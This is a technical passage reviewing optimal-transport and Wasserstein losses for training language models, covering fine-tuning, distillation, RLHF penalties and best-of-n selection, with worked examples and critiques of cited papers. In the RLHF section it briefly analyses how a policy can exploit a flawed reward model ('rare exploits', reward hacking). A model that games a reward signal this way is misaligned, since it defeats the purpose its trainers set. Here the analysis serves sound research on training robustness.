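The contraction result gives no reason to prefer a Wasserstein penalty between policies, because it depends on an update that multiplies numbers by γ, and policy training has no comparable operation on words. The Wasserstein distance can still measure how far apart two policies are when they favour entirely different words, if the ground cost reflects a useful kind of similarity.

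The sampling bias does carry over, because heads and tails could be two tokens, and training text usually contains only one next token for each context. A distillation loss that compares the teacher's and student's full next-token distributions avoids this bias.

C51's approach also transfers. A developer can spread a target over similar tokens and then fit it with KL, although the model will then learn the spread-out target and not the original one. Quantile regression transfers less easily because tokens have no natural order. The Cramér distance has a version for vectors, the energy distance, which needs only distances between items:

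2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the data, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the model. Minimising the first term alone would make the coin model predict one outcome with certainty, as minimising the sampled Wasserstein loss does. The last term lowers the loss as the model's predictions spread out, by exactly enough to cancel that bias. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the gradients remain unbiased for vectors.

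## How can a training loss recognise similar words?

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π(w) over the observed tokens w. For a given π(w), the loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. If the training text is "The vet examined the cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.4, the loss on that word is 0.92 whether the other 0.6 goes to "kitten" or to "table".

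The gradient does not distinguish between the two words either. It raises the logit of the observed token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its own probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this as a positive reward for the observed token and zero reward for the rest, which lose probability only because probabilities must sum to 1.

A model trained with cross-entropy can still learn that "kitten" fits this sentence, because other texts use "kitten" in similar contexts. With enough data, the distribution that minimises cross-entropy is the true one. A loss that accounts for word similarity could at best reach that distribution with fewer examples.

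### EMO

*EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) builds such a loss from the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. The ground cost between two tokens is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for those at right angles. The embeddings come from the output layer of a pretrained model and stay fixed during training. That layer tends to give similar vectors to tokens that follow similar contexts, so "glad" and "happy" should be close together, and "cat" and "galaxy" far apart.

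Finding the cheapest transport plan for a vocabulary of V tokens takes on the order of V³ log V steps. For 50,000 tokens, that is more than 10¹⁵ steps at every position in the text. The usual solvers also run outside the training software, which then can't compute gradients through them. Ren and colleagues therefore use a simpler plan, which spreads each token's probability over all tokens in proportion to the data distribution p. No plan can cost less than the cheapest one, so the cost of this plan is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance:

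Σ π(a) p(b) c(a, b).

In ordinary training text, p puts all its probability on the observed token w. The only possible plan then moves everything to w, so the bound is exact, and the loss is the average cost from the model's prediction to w:

Σ π(a) c(a, w).

If the cost between any two different tokens were 1, this would equal 1 − π(w), which is the total variation loss. That loss works well only when a model already predicts the material well.

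The gradient on the logit of token a is π(a)[c(a, w) − c̄], where c̄ is the average cost under the current prediction. Training therefore lowers the logits of tokens whose cost is above average and raises those of tokens whose cost is below it. Because cosine costs are bounded, learning can be slow when the model's predictions are poor. To address this, Ren and colleagues rescale the transport loss to the size of the cross-entropy loss and average the two, treating the scaling factor as a constant during training.

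The table gives the gradients for the vet example. A negative gradient raises a token's logit.

| Token | Probability | Cost to "cat" | Cross-entropy | Transport | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.4 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| kitten | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| table | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The transport loss alone raises "kitten" as well as "cat". The combined loss lowers "kitten", but less than a quarter as strongly as "table".

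### Results on older models

Ren and colleagues tested EMO on models now several generations old. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M on six collections of text and used MAUVE to compare the models' writing with human writing. They also trained LLaMA models on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested them on seven classification tasks and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 2 models on instructions and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

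| Model | Measure | Cross-entropy | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | MAUVE, six data sets | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| OPT-125M | MAUVE, six data sets | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | Accuracy, eight tasks | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | Accuracy, eight tasks | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Win rate, instructions | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Win rate, instructions | 67.3% | 79.1% |

The gains were uneven. LLaMA-7B improved by 12 points at recognising emotions in tweets but by only 3 on MMLU. With two other sets of instructions, Llama 2 7B's win rate rose by 3 to 4 points instead of 11.

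The experiments don't show that similarity between words caused these gains, because none included a shuffled or uniform cost for comparison. The closest baseline was TaiLr, the loss based on total variation, which averaged 78.0 on MAUVE with GPT-2. But Ren and colleagues set its parameter γ between 0.7 and 0.9 in that test, far above the values that worked best for Ji and colleagues.

Another test used training text written by GPT-2-Large, so the true distribution was known. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. GPT-2-Large's perplexity was 56 on text written by the model trained with EMO and 114 on text written by the model trained with cross-entropy. But on held-out text, the EMO model's own perplexity was higher than the cross-entropy model's (74.9 against 70.1), so its forward KL from the true distribution was about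 0.07 nats per token larger. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to EMO giving probability to plausible alternatives. A model that had become more concentrated on typical words could also produce both results.

### Why transport alone favours a central word

With single observed tokens, the transport loss has the same sampling bias as the Wasserstein distance in the coin example. Averaged over the data, it becomes

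Σ π(a) C(a), where C(a) = Σ p(b) c(a, b).

C(a) is the average cost from token a to the words that actually occur. The loss is linear in π, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the token with the smallest C(a).

Suppose a context continues with "cat" 40 per cent of the time, "dog" 40 per cent and "animal" 20 per cent. The cost is 0.6 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.3 between either of them and "animal". The expected cost C is then 0.30 for "cat" or "dog" and 0.24 for "animal". A model that minimises this loss therefore always writes "animal", even though it is the least common of the three.

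Ren and colleagues acknowledge the problem for targets that spread probability over several tokens, and propose Σ |π(a) − p(a)| C(a) instead. This loss is zero when the model matches p, but computing it requires knowing p. When the target is a single observed token, it reduces to the original loss.

Adding cross-entropy prevents the collapse but does not remove the bias. If the transport loss has weight k relative to cross-entropy, the optimum is

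π(a) = p(a) / (μ + k C(a)),

where μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reciprocal form that a forward KL penalty produces, with −C(a) as the reward. Every word in the data keeps some probability, but central words gain at the expense of others. If k is the ratio of the two average losses, as EMO's rescaling suggests, the optimum in the example is 38, 38 and 24 per cent. The distortion is larger for an isolated word. If two words with a cost of 1 between them follow a context 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the optimum gives them 97 and 3 per cent.

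A squared loss avoids the bias. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, minimise

Σ K(a, b) r(a) r(b),

where r is the model's distribution minus the target and K(a, b) is larger for more similar tokens. Averaged over observed tokens, this equals the same expression with the true distribution as the target, plus a constant. The true distribution is therefore optimal, as it is for the Cramér and energy distances.

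It is the only optimum if K is positive definite, meaning that the sum is positive for every nonzero r. Plain dot products between embeddings are not positive definite in this sense, because with 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional embeddings, many distributions have the same average embedding. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) applies a similar squared loss to features of whole continuations. This loss recovers the true distribution if the features are expressive enough, and in practice the method adds cross-entropy to it.

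### Transport between a teacher and a student

In distillation, the teacher gives a probability for every token, so a transport loss can compare full distributions without this sampling bias. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that share a vocabulary. It weights each movement of probability from one token to another by the distance between their embeddings in the teacher.

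Fast transport solvers add an entropy bonus with weight ε, which favours spread-out plans, so the best student is more spread out than the teacher. If the teacher is certain of "cat" and ε is 0.1, the best student under the costs in the vet example gives "cat" 88 per cent and "kitten" 12 per cent. WASD corrects this with the Sinkhorn divergence, which takes the regularised distance between teacher and student and subtracts half of each distribution's regularised distance to itself. For suitable costs, the result is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

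As a further approximation, the software lets probability move only between each token and its nearest neighbours, usually eight, so two distributions may have no valid transport plan. It also runs the solver for just ten rounds. The loss used in training therefore only approximates the Sinkhorn divergence. Training still took about twice as long as with the other methods and used 20 per cent more memory.

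Na and colleagues first compared losses by distilling a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into one with 0.1 billion. They scored each distilled model by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers, averaged over five sets of instructions.

| Loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 17.2 |
| Reverse KL | 19.4 |
| Generalised Jensen-Shannon | 20.3 |
| Total variation | 20.5 |
| Concrete score matching, the best earlier method | 21.5 |
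| WASD | 22.5 |

They then tested whether the costs mattered, in a stronger training setup and with three runs for each version. WASD scored 23.9 with the real costs, 23.5 with costs shuffled between tokens and 22.1 with a uniform cost. The best earlier method in that setup scored 23.4. Using the real word similarities instead of shuffled ones therefore added about 0.4 points, much less than the three-point gap between forward KL and total variation in the table. ROUGE-L may understate the benefit because it doesn't count synonyms as matches.

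The gains were also small with newer models. Replacing forward KL with WASD when distilling Qwen2.5-7B into a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised win rates on three instruction benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Cui, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Sinkhorn Distance Minimization for Knowledge Distillation*, apply transport mainly to classification, where a teacher may output only a few numbers per example. They compare a whole batch at once, and the cost of a move is the difference between the teacher's output for one example and the student's output for another. They add this loss to cross-entropy and KL. It can capture relations between examples, but it contains no information about which words are similar.

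### Different vocabularies

A token-by-token KL divergence requires both models to have the same vocabulary, and models from different developers often don't. Bloomz, for example, has 30 per cent of Mistral's tokens. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) proposed universal logit distillation for this case. It pads the smaller vocabulary with zeros, sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, and adds up the absolute differences rank by rank.

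This formula comes from setting every transport cost to 1. Taken literally, that would make every transport plan cost the same. The sorted sum is in effect a Wasserstein distance between two lists of probabilities, ignoring which word each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is zero. The method therefore transfers the teacher's confidence, while the student learns which words to predict from cross-entropy on text written by the teacher.

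The new loss still helped when Boizard and colleagues distilled Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B into three students with 350 to 560 million parameters. Compared with training on the teacher's text alone, it raised the average score from 72.0 to 74.3 on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 26.1 to 27.1 on dialogue summaries. In a separate test with one pair of models, training with the new loss on half the data gave better results than ordinary training on all of it.

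Later methods are meant to restore the link between probabilities and words. According to *X-Token* (2026), the GOLD method applies KL directly to tokens that appear in both vocabularies and uses the sorted loss only for the rest. *Multi-Level Optimal Transport for Universal Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation on Language Models* (2024) adds transport across whole sequences, and *CoT2Align* (2025) uses transport to align chains of reasoning. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes methods that avoid transport and instead compare the two models' likelihoods for the same stretch of text, however each model divides it into tokens.

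### What embedding distance misses

Embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. "Happy" and "sad", for example, both describe people, feelings and days. If the distance between "positive" and "negative" is 0.2, training with the transport loss on a medical report containing "The biopsy was positive" could also raise the probability of "negative", as it did for "kitten".

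The model's internal activations may contain information about opposites that cosine distance misses. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to identify how two words are related. Averaged over layers, the classifiers recognised 91 per cent of antonym pairs and 72 per cent of synonym pairs. A ground cost could use such a classifier alongside cosine distance to keep opposites apart.

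*PLOT* (2026), a method for preference learning, discards even more information. It defines the cost as the difference between the lengths of two embeddings and ignores their direction, so two vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions have a cost of zero.

Sentence embeddings can miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and finds a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic. A loss that compares whole sentences using such embeddings would hardly penalise a student for reversing the teacher's answer.

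For numbers, a developer can measure distance by numerical value instead. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes Number Token Loss, whose Wasserstein version multiplies each digit's probability by its distance from the correct digit. Another version squares the difference between the average prediction and the correct digit, but this difference is zero if the answer is 5 and the model gives 4 and 6 a probability of one half each.

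A loss that correctly measures the distance between individual digits can still rank whole numbers wrongly. If the answer is 200, the digits of 199 are off by 1, 9 and 9, while those of 100 are off by 1, 0 and 0, so the worse answer has the smaller loss. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) addresses this by giving more weight to the leading digits and comparing the complete numbers.

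Other methods spread the target over nearby values and fit it with KL or cross-entropy, much as C51 does with returns. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) adds a term of this kind to cross-entropy. Gaussian cross-entropy, a baseline in Zuo and colleagues' study, replaces the original target. With its usual setting, the target for the digit 5 is 79 per cent on 5 and about 11 per cent each on 4 and 6, so sampling from a model that fits this target perfectly would often give the wrong digit. Zuo and colleagues report that adding their squared loss to cross-entropy improves accuracy over both cross-entropy alone and these alternatives in arithmetic, mathematical reasoning, and reading clocks and charts.

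A fixed distance between words also can't adapt to context. "Cat" and "kitten" are interchangeable in the vet's report but not in a crossword, and swapping "<" for ">" usually breaks a program. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) avoids distances by listing synonyms that fit each sentence and rewarding the model for their total probability. For "this sticker can be placed", the list includes "attached" and "put". Ignoring similarity can be an advantage when there is no reliable way to measure it. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) argues this for cross-entropy when neighbouring tokens have unrelated meanings.

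## What does a Wasserstein penalty change in training from human feedback?

In RLHF, the Wasserstein distance can serve as the penalty to the reference, so that training maximises E[r] − βW(π, π_ref).

### Where the best policy sends probability

Let T(y, y′) be the probability that a transport plan moves from the reference's response y′ to the policy's response y. With the plan's cost in place of W, the objective becomes

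Σ T(y, y′) [r(y) − βc(y, y′)].

The amounts that leave y′ must add up to π_ref(y′), but they can go to any response. The best plan therefore sends all of y′'s probability to the response y with the highest r(y) − βc(y, y′).

Suppose the reference model almost always outputs "cat", and the rewards are 0 for "cat", 0.3 for "kitten" and 0.5 for "table". The distance from "cat" is 0.2 to "kitten" and 1 to "table". With a Wasserstein penalty and β = 0.4, the reward minus the penalty is 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 for "kitten" and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for "table", so the probability moves to "kitten". Total variation treats all different words as 1 apart, which lowers "kitten" to −0.1 and leaves "table" at 0.1, so the probability moves to "table".

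Like the total variation optimum, the Wasserstein optimum changes in jumps as β varies. The policy outputs "cat" when β is above 1.5, "kitten" when β is between 0.25 and 1.5, and "table" when β is below 0.25.

The rule also does not depend on how likely the destination was under the reference. Suppose the reference writes a certain misspelling of "cat" once in a billion times. Moving probability from "cat" to the misspelling has a transport cost of 0.05, and a flaw in the reward model gives the misspelling a reward of 0.03. At β = 0.4 the penalty for the move is 0.02, which is less than the reward, so if the misspelling were the only alternative, the optimal policy would always write it. Reverse KL with the same β would raise its odds by only 8 per cent. A Wasserstein penalty can thus move probability to outputs that the reference almost never produces, provided the transport cost is low.

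This makes the Wasserstein penalty a weak defence against rare exploits. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01, equal to the total variation distance, if the exploit is at a distance of 1 from ordinary responses. The Wasserstein distance is smaller if the exploit resembles ordinary text.

Omura, Mukuta and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, describing the Wasserstein distance as robust to out-of-distribution data. Their method matches or beats widely used ones on D4RL, a benchmark of mostly simulated control tasks. This result may not carry over to language models, because nearby actions in such tasks usually have similar effects, while tokens with nearby embeddings can have opposite meanings.

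### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) adds a Wasserstein penalty to PPO. The method, WPR, measures the distance between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at each position and adds up these distances along the response. The ground cost is the straight-line distance between two tokens' embeddings, which stay fixed during training.

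Like WASD in distillation, WPR speeds up the search for a plan with an entropy bonus, here with weight 1/λ:

minimise Σ T(a, b) c(a, b) − H(T)/λ, where H(T) = −Σ T(a, b)[log T(a, b) − 1].

A larger λ brings the result closer to the exact distance. The smoothing also makes the optimum change gradually instead of jumping, because probability from reference word b spreads over destinations a in proportion to exp[(λ/β)(r(a) − βc(a, b))]. In the example, λ = 10 gives "kitten" 95 per cent of the probability and "table" 5 per cent. At λ = 100, the setting in the paper, "kitten" gets nearly all of it.

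The plan's rows must add up to the policy's probabilities and its columns to the reference's. Give each row constraint a multiplier φ(a) and each column constraint a multiplier ψ(b). At the minimum,

c(a, b) + (1/λ) log T(a, b) = φ(a) + ψ(b),

which rearranges to

T(a, b) = s(a) e^(−λc(a, b)) t(b), with s(a) = e^(λφ(a)) and t(b) = e^(λψ(b)).

Therefore φ(a) = (1/λ) log s(a). Na and colleagues define the row factor s this way in their proof but print φ with a minus sign, which would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model. Their measured penalties rise with KL, so their software presumably uses the correct sign.

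The multiplier φ(a) measures how fast the distance grows as the policy gives more probability to a. WPR subtracts βφ(a) from the reward for each token the policy generates, where PPO normally subtracts β times the log-ratio.

In the four-word example, policy A swaps "cat" and "kitten", and its exact φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat". Policy B swaps "cat" and "table", and its exact φ is 1 higher for "table" than for "cat". The corresponding gap in the log-ratio is 3.89 for both policies. Under the exact Wasserstein distance, φ can't differ between two words the policy uses by more than the distance between those words, however far the policy has drifted.

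### Why training can treat φ as fixed

The value of φ changes with the policy, so a full gradient might seem to need the derivative of φ as well. It does not, because φ and ψ are themselves the solution of a maximisation, called the dual problem:

maximise Σ φ(a) π(a) + Σ ψ(b) π_ref(b) − (1/λ) Σ e^(λ[φ(a) + ψ(b) − c(a, b)]).

At a maximum, small changes in φ and ψ leave the total unchanged to first order, so only the direct effect of π(a) remains, and its slope is φ(a). Adding the same constant to every φ(a) does not change this gradient, because probabilities sum to 1.

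Na and colleagues argue instead that everything except Σ φ(a) π(a) is constant with respect to the policy. That isn't strictly true, because ψ also depends on the policy, but the gradient at each position is still correct.

PPO also counts penalties from later in the response against each token. Under reverse KL, the average of those penalties equals the KL divergence. WPR only approximates this longer-range penalty, because the average of φ omits the part of the distance that comes from ψ.

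### The Sinkhorn algorithm

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors s and t by correcting the row totals and column totals in turn:

1. Compute K(a, b) = e^(−λc(a, b)) and set every t(b) to 1.
2. Match the rows to the policy with s(a) = π(a) / Σ K(a, b) t(b), summing over b.
3. Match the columns to the reference with t(b) = π_ref(b) / Σ K(a, b) s(a), summing over a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until φ stops changing or the program reaches its limit.

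Suppose the reference gives "cat" probability 0.9 and "kitten" 0.1, the policy reverses these probabilities, and the ground cost between the two words is 0.2. With λ = 100, φ is 0.02 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" after one round. The gap then grows by about 0.044 per round, which is the difference between the two words' log-ratios (4.39) divided by λ, and levels off at 0.22 in the sixth round. The algorithm therefore produces roughly a scaled KL penalty in its early rounds, and the ground cost matters only once the gap reaches it. For a pair of words with a ground cost of 1, the gap would take more than 20 rounds to reach it.

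WPR used at most 10 rounds for summaries and 50 for dialogue. The average distance between the policy's ten most likely next tokens was about 3.6, and Na and colleagues do not mention rescaling these distances. If the software did not rescale them, ten rounds would often be too few for φ to converge, and WPR on summaries would act much like a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0045, close to the KL baseline's 0.005. The paper does show φ converging, but in the dialogue runs, which allowed up to 50 rounds.

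Two shortcuts keep the computation small. First, probability can move from a token only to its 512 nearest neighbours. Second, at each position, the program keeps only the sampled token and the 128 most likely tokens from each model, and merges the rest into one extra entry. That leaves at most 258 entries per position instead of the whole vocabulary.

The infinite distances also remove the upper limit on the penalty for shifting to a distant word, so that penalty can keep growing from round to round. This restores some protection against unrelated outputs, though an exploit that uses nearby words still incurs only a small penalty.

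The extra computation raised training time by 2.5 per cent, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps. Peak memory on one processor rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly from storing the costs.

### Results against other divergences

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and to hold helpful conversations (Anthropic HH). For each penalty, they chose β from eight values. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of the model trained with reverse KL. The last column gives the dialogue models' MT-Bench scores out of 10.

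| Penalty | Win rate over reverse KL, TL;DR | Win rate over reverse KL, HH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | – | – | 4.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 | 4.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 | 4.20 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.524 | 4.26 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 | 4.07 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 | 4.14 |
| Wasserstein (WPR) | 0.608 | 0.616 | 4.27 |

WPR came first on all three measures, though its lead on MT-Bench was tiny. Its advantage over reverse KL was smaller with other models. The win rate was 0.560 on dialogue with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and 0.532 on summaries with Gemma-7B. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8 per cent of 5,000 programming problems on the first attempt after training with WPR and 8.3 per cent after training with reverse KL.

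Each main win rate comes from 50 prompts drawn five times, or 250 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gains with Gemma-2B are larger than this error, but the Gemma-7B result could easily be a tie. The error doesn't include variation between training runs. GPT-4o was the only judge of the summaries and dialogues.

### A flaw in the f-divergence baselines

The comparison with the other f-divergences has a more serious problem. PPO treats the penalty in the reward as a fixed number, so the correct penalty for a token is f′(u), the slope of the function f that defines the divergence. Na and colleagues instead used f(u)/u, which averages to the divergence but gives the correct gradient only for reverse KL.

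The table applies both formulas to policy A, where u is 1/7 for "cat" and 7 for "kitten". It omits constants that do not affect training.

| Penalty | "cat", as used | "kitten", as used | "cat", correct | "kitten", correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −1.95 | 1.95 | −1.95 | 1.95 |
| Forward KL | 13.62 | −0.28 | −7.00 | −0.14 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2.53 | 0.36 | −1.39 | 0.56 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 5.42 | 0.77 | −3.29 | 1.24 |
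| Total variation | 3.00 | 0.43 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 5.14 | 5.14 | −1.71 | 12.00 |

To pull the policy back towards the reference model, a penalty must be lower for "cat", which the policy now underweights, than for the other word. When the penalty is f(u)/u, chi-squared penalises both words equally, while forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, the α-divergence and total variation penalise "cat" more and so push the policy further from the reference model. Na and colleagues attribute the poor summaries under forward KL and total variation to exploding probability ratios, but the wrong gradient could also explain them. Their experiment tests WPR against reverse KL but gives little evidence about the other divergences.

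### Did word similarity cause the gain?

The ablations on summaries changed one setting at a time. The default win rate over reverse KL was 0.608.

| Change | Win rate over reverse KL |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance as the cost | 0.644 |
| 256 neighbours instead of 512 | 0.572 |
| 64 likeliest tokens instead of 128 | 0.528 |
| λ = 10 instead of 100 | 0.552 |
| 5 Sinkhorn rounds instead of 10 | 0.328 |
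| 30 Sinkhorn rounds instead of 10 | 0.536 |

The sharp drop with five rounds fits the two-word example, where stopping early weakens the penalty at the same β. Taking the transport costs from the larger Gemma-7B did not help Gemma-2B either, and its win rate was 0.556.

None of these runs used shuffled or uniform costs, so they can't isolate the effect of similarity. In distillation, shuffling the costs in WASD lowered its score by only 0.4 points.

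The penalty values give some indirect evidence. When asked for the largest fair in Massachusetts, the trained model began its answer with "The largest fairs". At "fairs", where the policy had replaced a word with a closely related one, the KL penalty was high and the Wasserstein penalty was low. Across the TL;DR run, however, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917. Na and colleagues also checked whether a low penalty went with a high BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning the reference's and the policy's responses are. On summaries, the correlation was 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL. On dialogue, it was 0.17 for Wasserstein and 0.02 for KL.

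The WPR paper reports that the average distance between the ten most likely next tokens fell from 3.78 to 3.59, and takes this as evidence that WPR made word choice more coherent. The distance would also fall if the model had narrowed its choice to near-synonyms. The paper cites reverse KL's loss of variety as a motive for WPR, but does not measure the variety of responses in its main experiments or its appendix. It also does not track a separate true reward during training, so WPR's effect on reward hacking remains unknown.

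WPR trained stably over a wider range of β than the f-divergences did, but the best value was still 100 times larger for summaries (0.05) than for dialogue (0.0005). At 0.0005, a ground cost of 4 adds only 0.002 to a token's penalty. The dialogue model may therefore have trained with almost no penalty, and the paper reports no run with β = 0 for comparison.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A Wasserstein term can also work without training, in best-of-n sampling, where each extra sample raises the chance of selecting a response that the reward model overrates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality fell once n exceeded 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

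Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a term for how typical each response is. Their method picks the response y with the highest

r(y) + β × (average similarity between y and the n samples),

where similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings. Choosing y amounts to a policy that puts all its probability on y. As with a single observed word in EMO, everything must move to y, so the Wasserstein distance is simply the average cost. If the cost is minus the similarity, the rule maximises r(y) − βW.

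Suppose one response has a reward of 1.2 and an average similarity of 0.3, while another has 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 0.5, their scores are 1.35 and 1.4, so the second, more typical response is selected. Every candidate comes from the reference model, so there is no risk of selecting text that the reference model never generates.

Reverse KL works poorly here. For a policy that always gives the response y, it equals −log π_ref(y), which depends on the exact wording and tends to grow with length. Across 128 responses to a question about Broadway actors, it ranged from 627 to 5,870. It also treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different responses. In most of Jinnai and colleagues' tests, adding a KL term did not improve on plain best-of-n.

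The experiments with the Wasserstein version used two language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, up to 128 samples and three weak reward models. The reward models' rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus, a stronger model used in place of the true reward. The Wasserstein version beat plain best-of-n in most settings. Training with DPO on the responses it selected also produced better models than training on those selected by plain best-of-n.

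The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the data and the reward model. Ten prompts scored by Eurus were enough to find a good value, but a developer would need a trusted score like this. The term also favours central responses, just as a transport loss favours central words, so it may pass over a better response that is unusual.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee using a different method. Its regularised version acts like best-of-n with a cap on n, so performance does not fall as the number of samples grows. According to the paper, this had previously been proved only for a chi-squared version.

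### Wasserstein balls around the reward

An RLHF method with "Wasserstein" in its name may use the distance to describe uncertainty about the reward rather than to compare policies. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned one and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. The ground cost compares lists of rewards, so it does not account for which words or responses are similar.

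Only the average reward of each response affects a policy's expected reward. For each prompt, we can therefore replace the set of distributions with all lists of rewards whose total absolute change from the learned rewards is at most δ, and we no longer need the Wasserstein distance.

A standard robust method maximises the worst-case reward. The new method, DRRO, minimises the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same altered rewards. If an adversary raises the reward of response k by δ, the best policy can earn r(k) + δ, while the current policy gains only δπ(k). The worst regret is therefore

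max over k of [r(k) + δ − δπ(k)] − E_π[r].

The adversary picks a response with a high reward and a low probability, so DRRO gives such responses more probability. The table shows both optima for three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| δ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret (DRRO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.25, 0.75) |
| 6 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.17, 0.33, 0.5) |

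DRRO makes more use of the learned ranking than the standard robust method does. Wang and colleagues prove that it achieves at least as much true reward as that method if the reward model ranks all responses correctly. This condition is hard to meet, because the most damaging exploits are bad responses that the reward model ranks near the top.

Neither optimum involves the reference model. As δ grows, both approach a uniform distribution over all possible texts, including gibberish. In practice, training starts from an ordinary model and samples from it, which keeps the policy far from that limit. The algorithm adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards and raises δ as the policy's KL from its starting point grows, but it does not penalise the KL itself.

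Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on dialogue prompts and used the score from a separate reward model as the true reward. Averaged over five runs, the true reward peaked at 1.43 with DRRO, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with the standard robust method. The comparison did not include an ordinary KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether DRRO could replace one. The researchers also used the separate reward model to help choose the settings and to find each peak. A developer without a trusted score would not know when to stop training.
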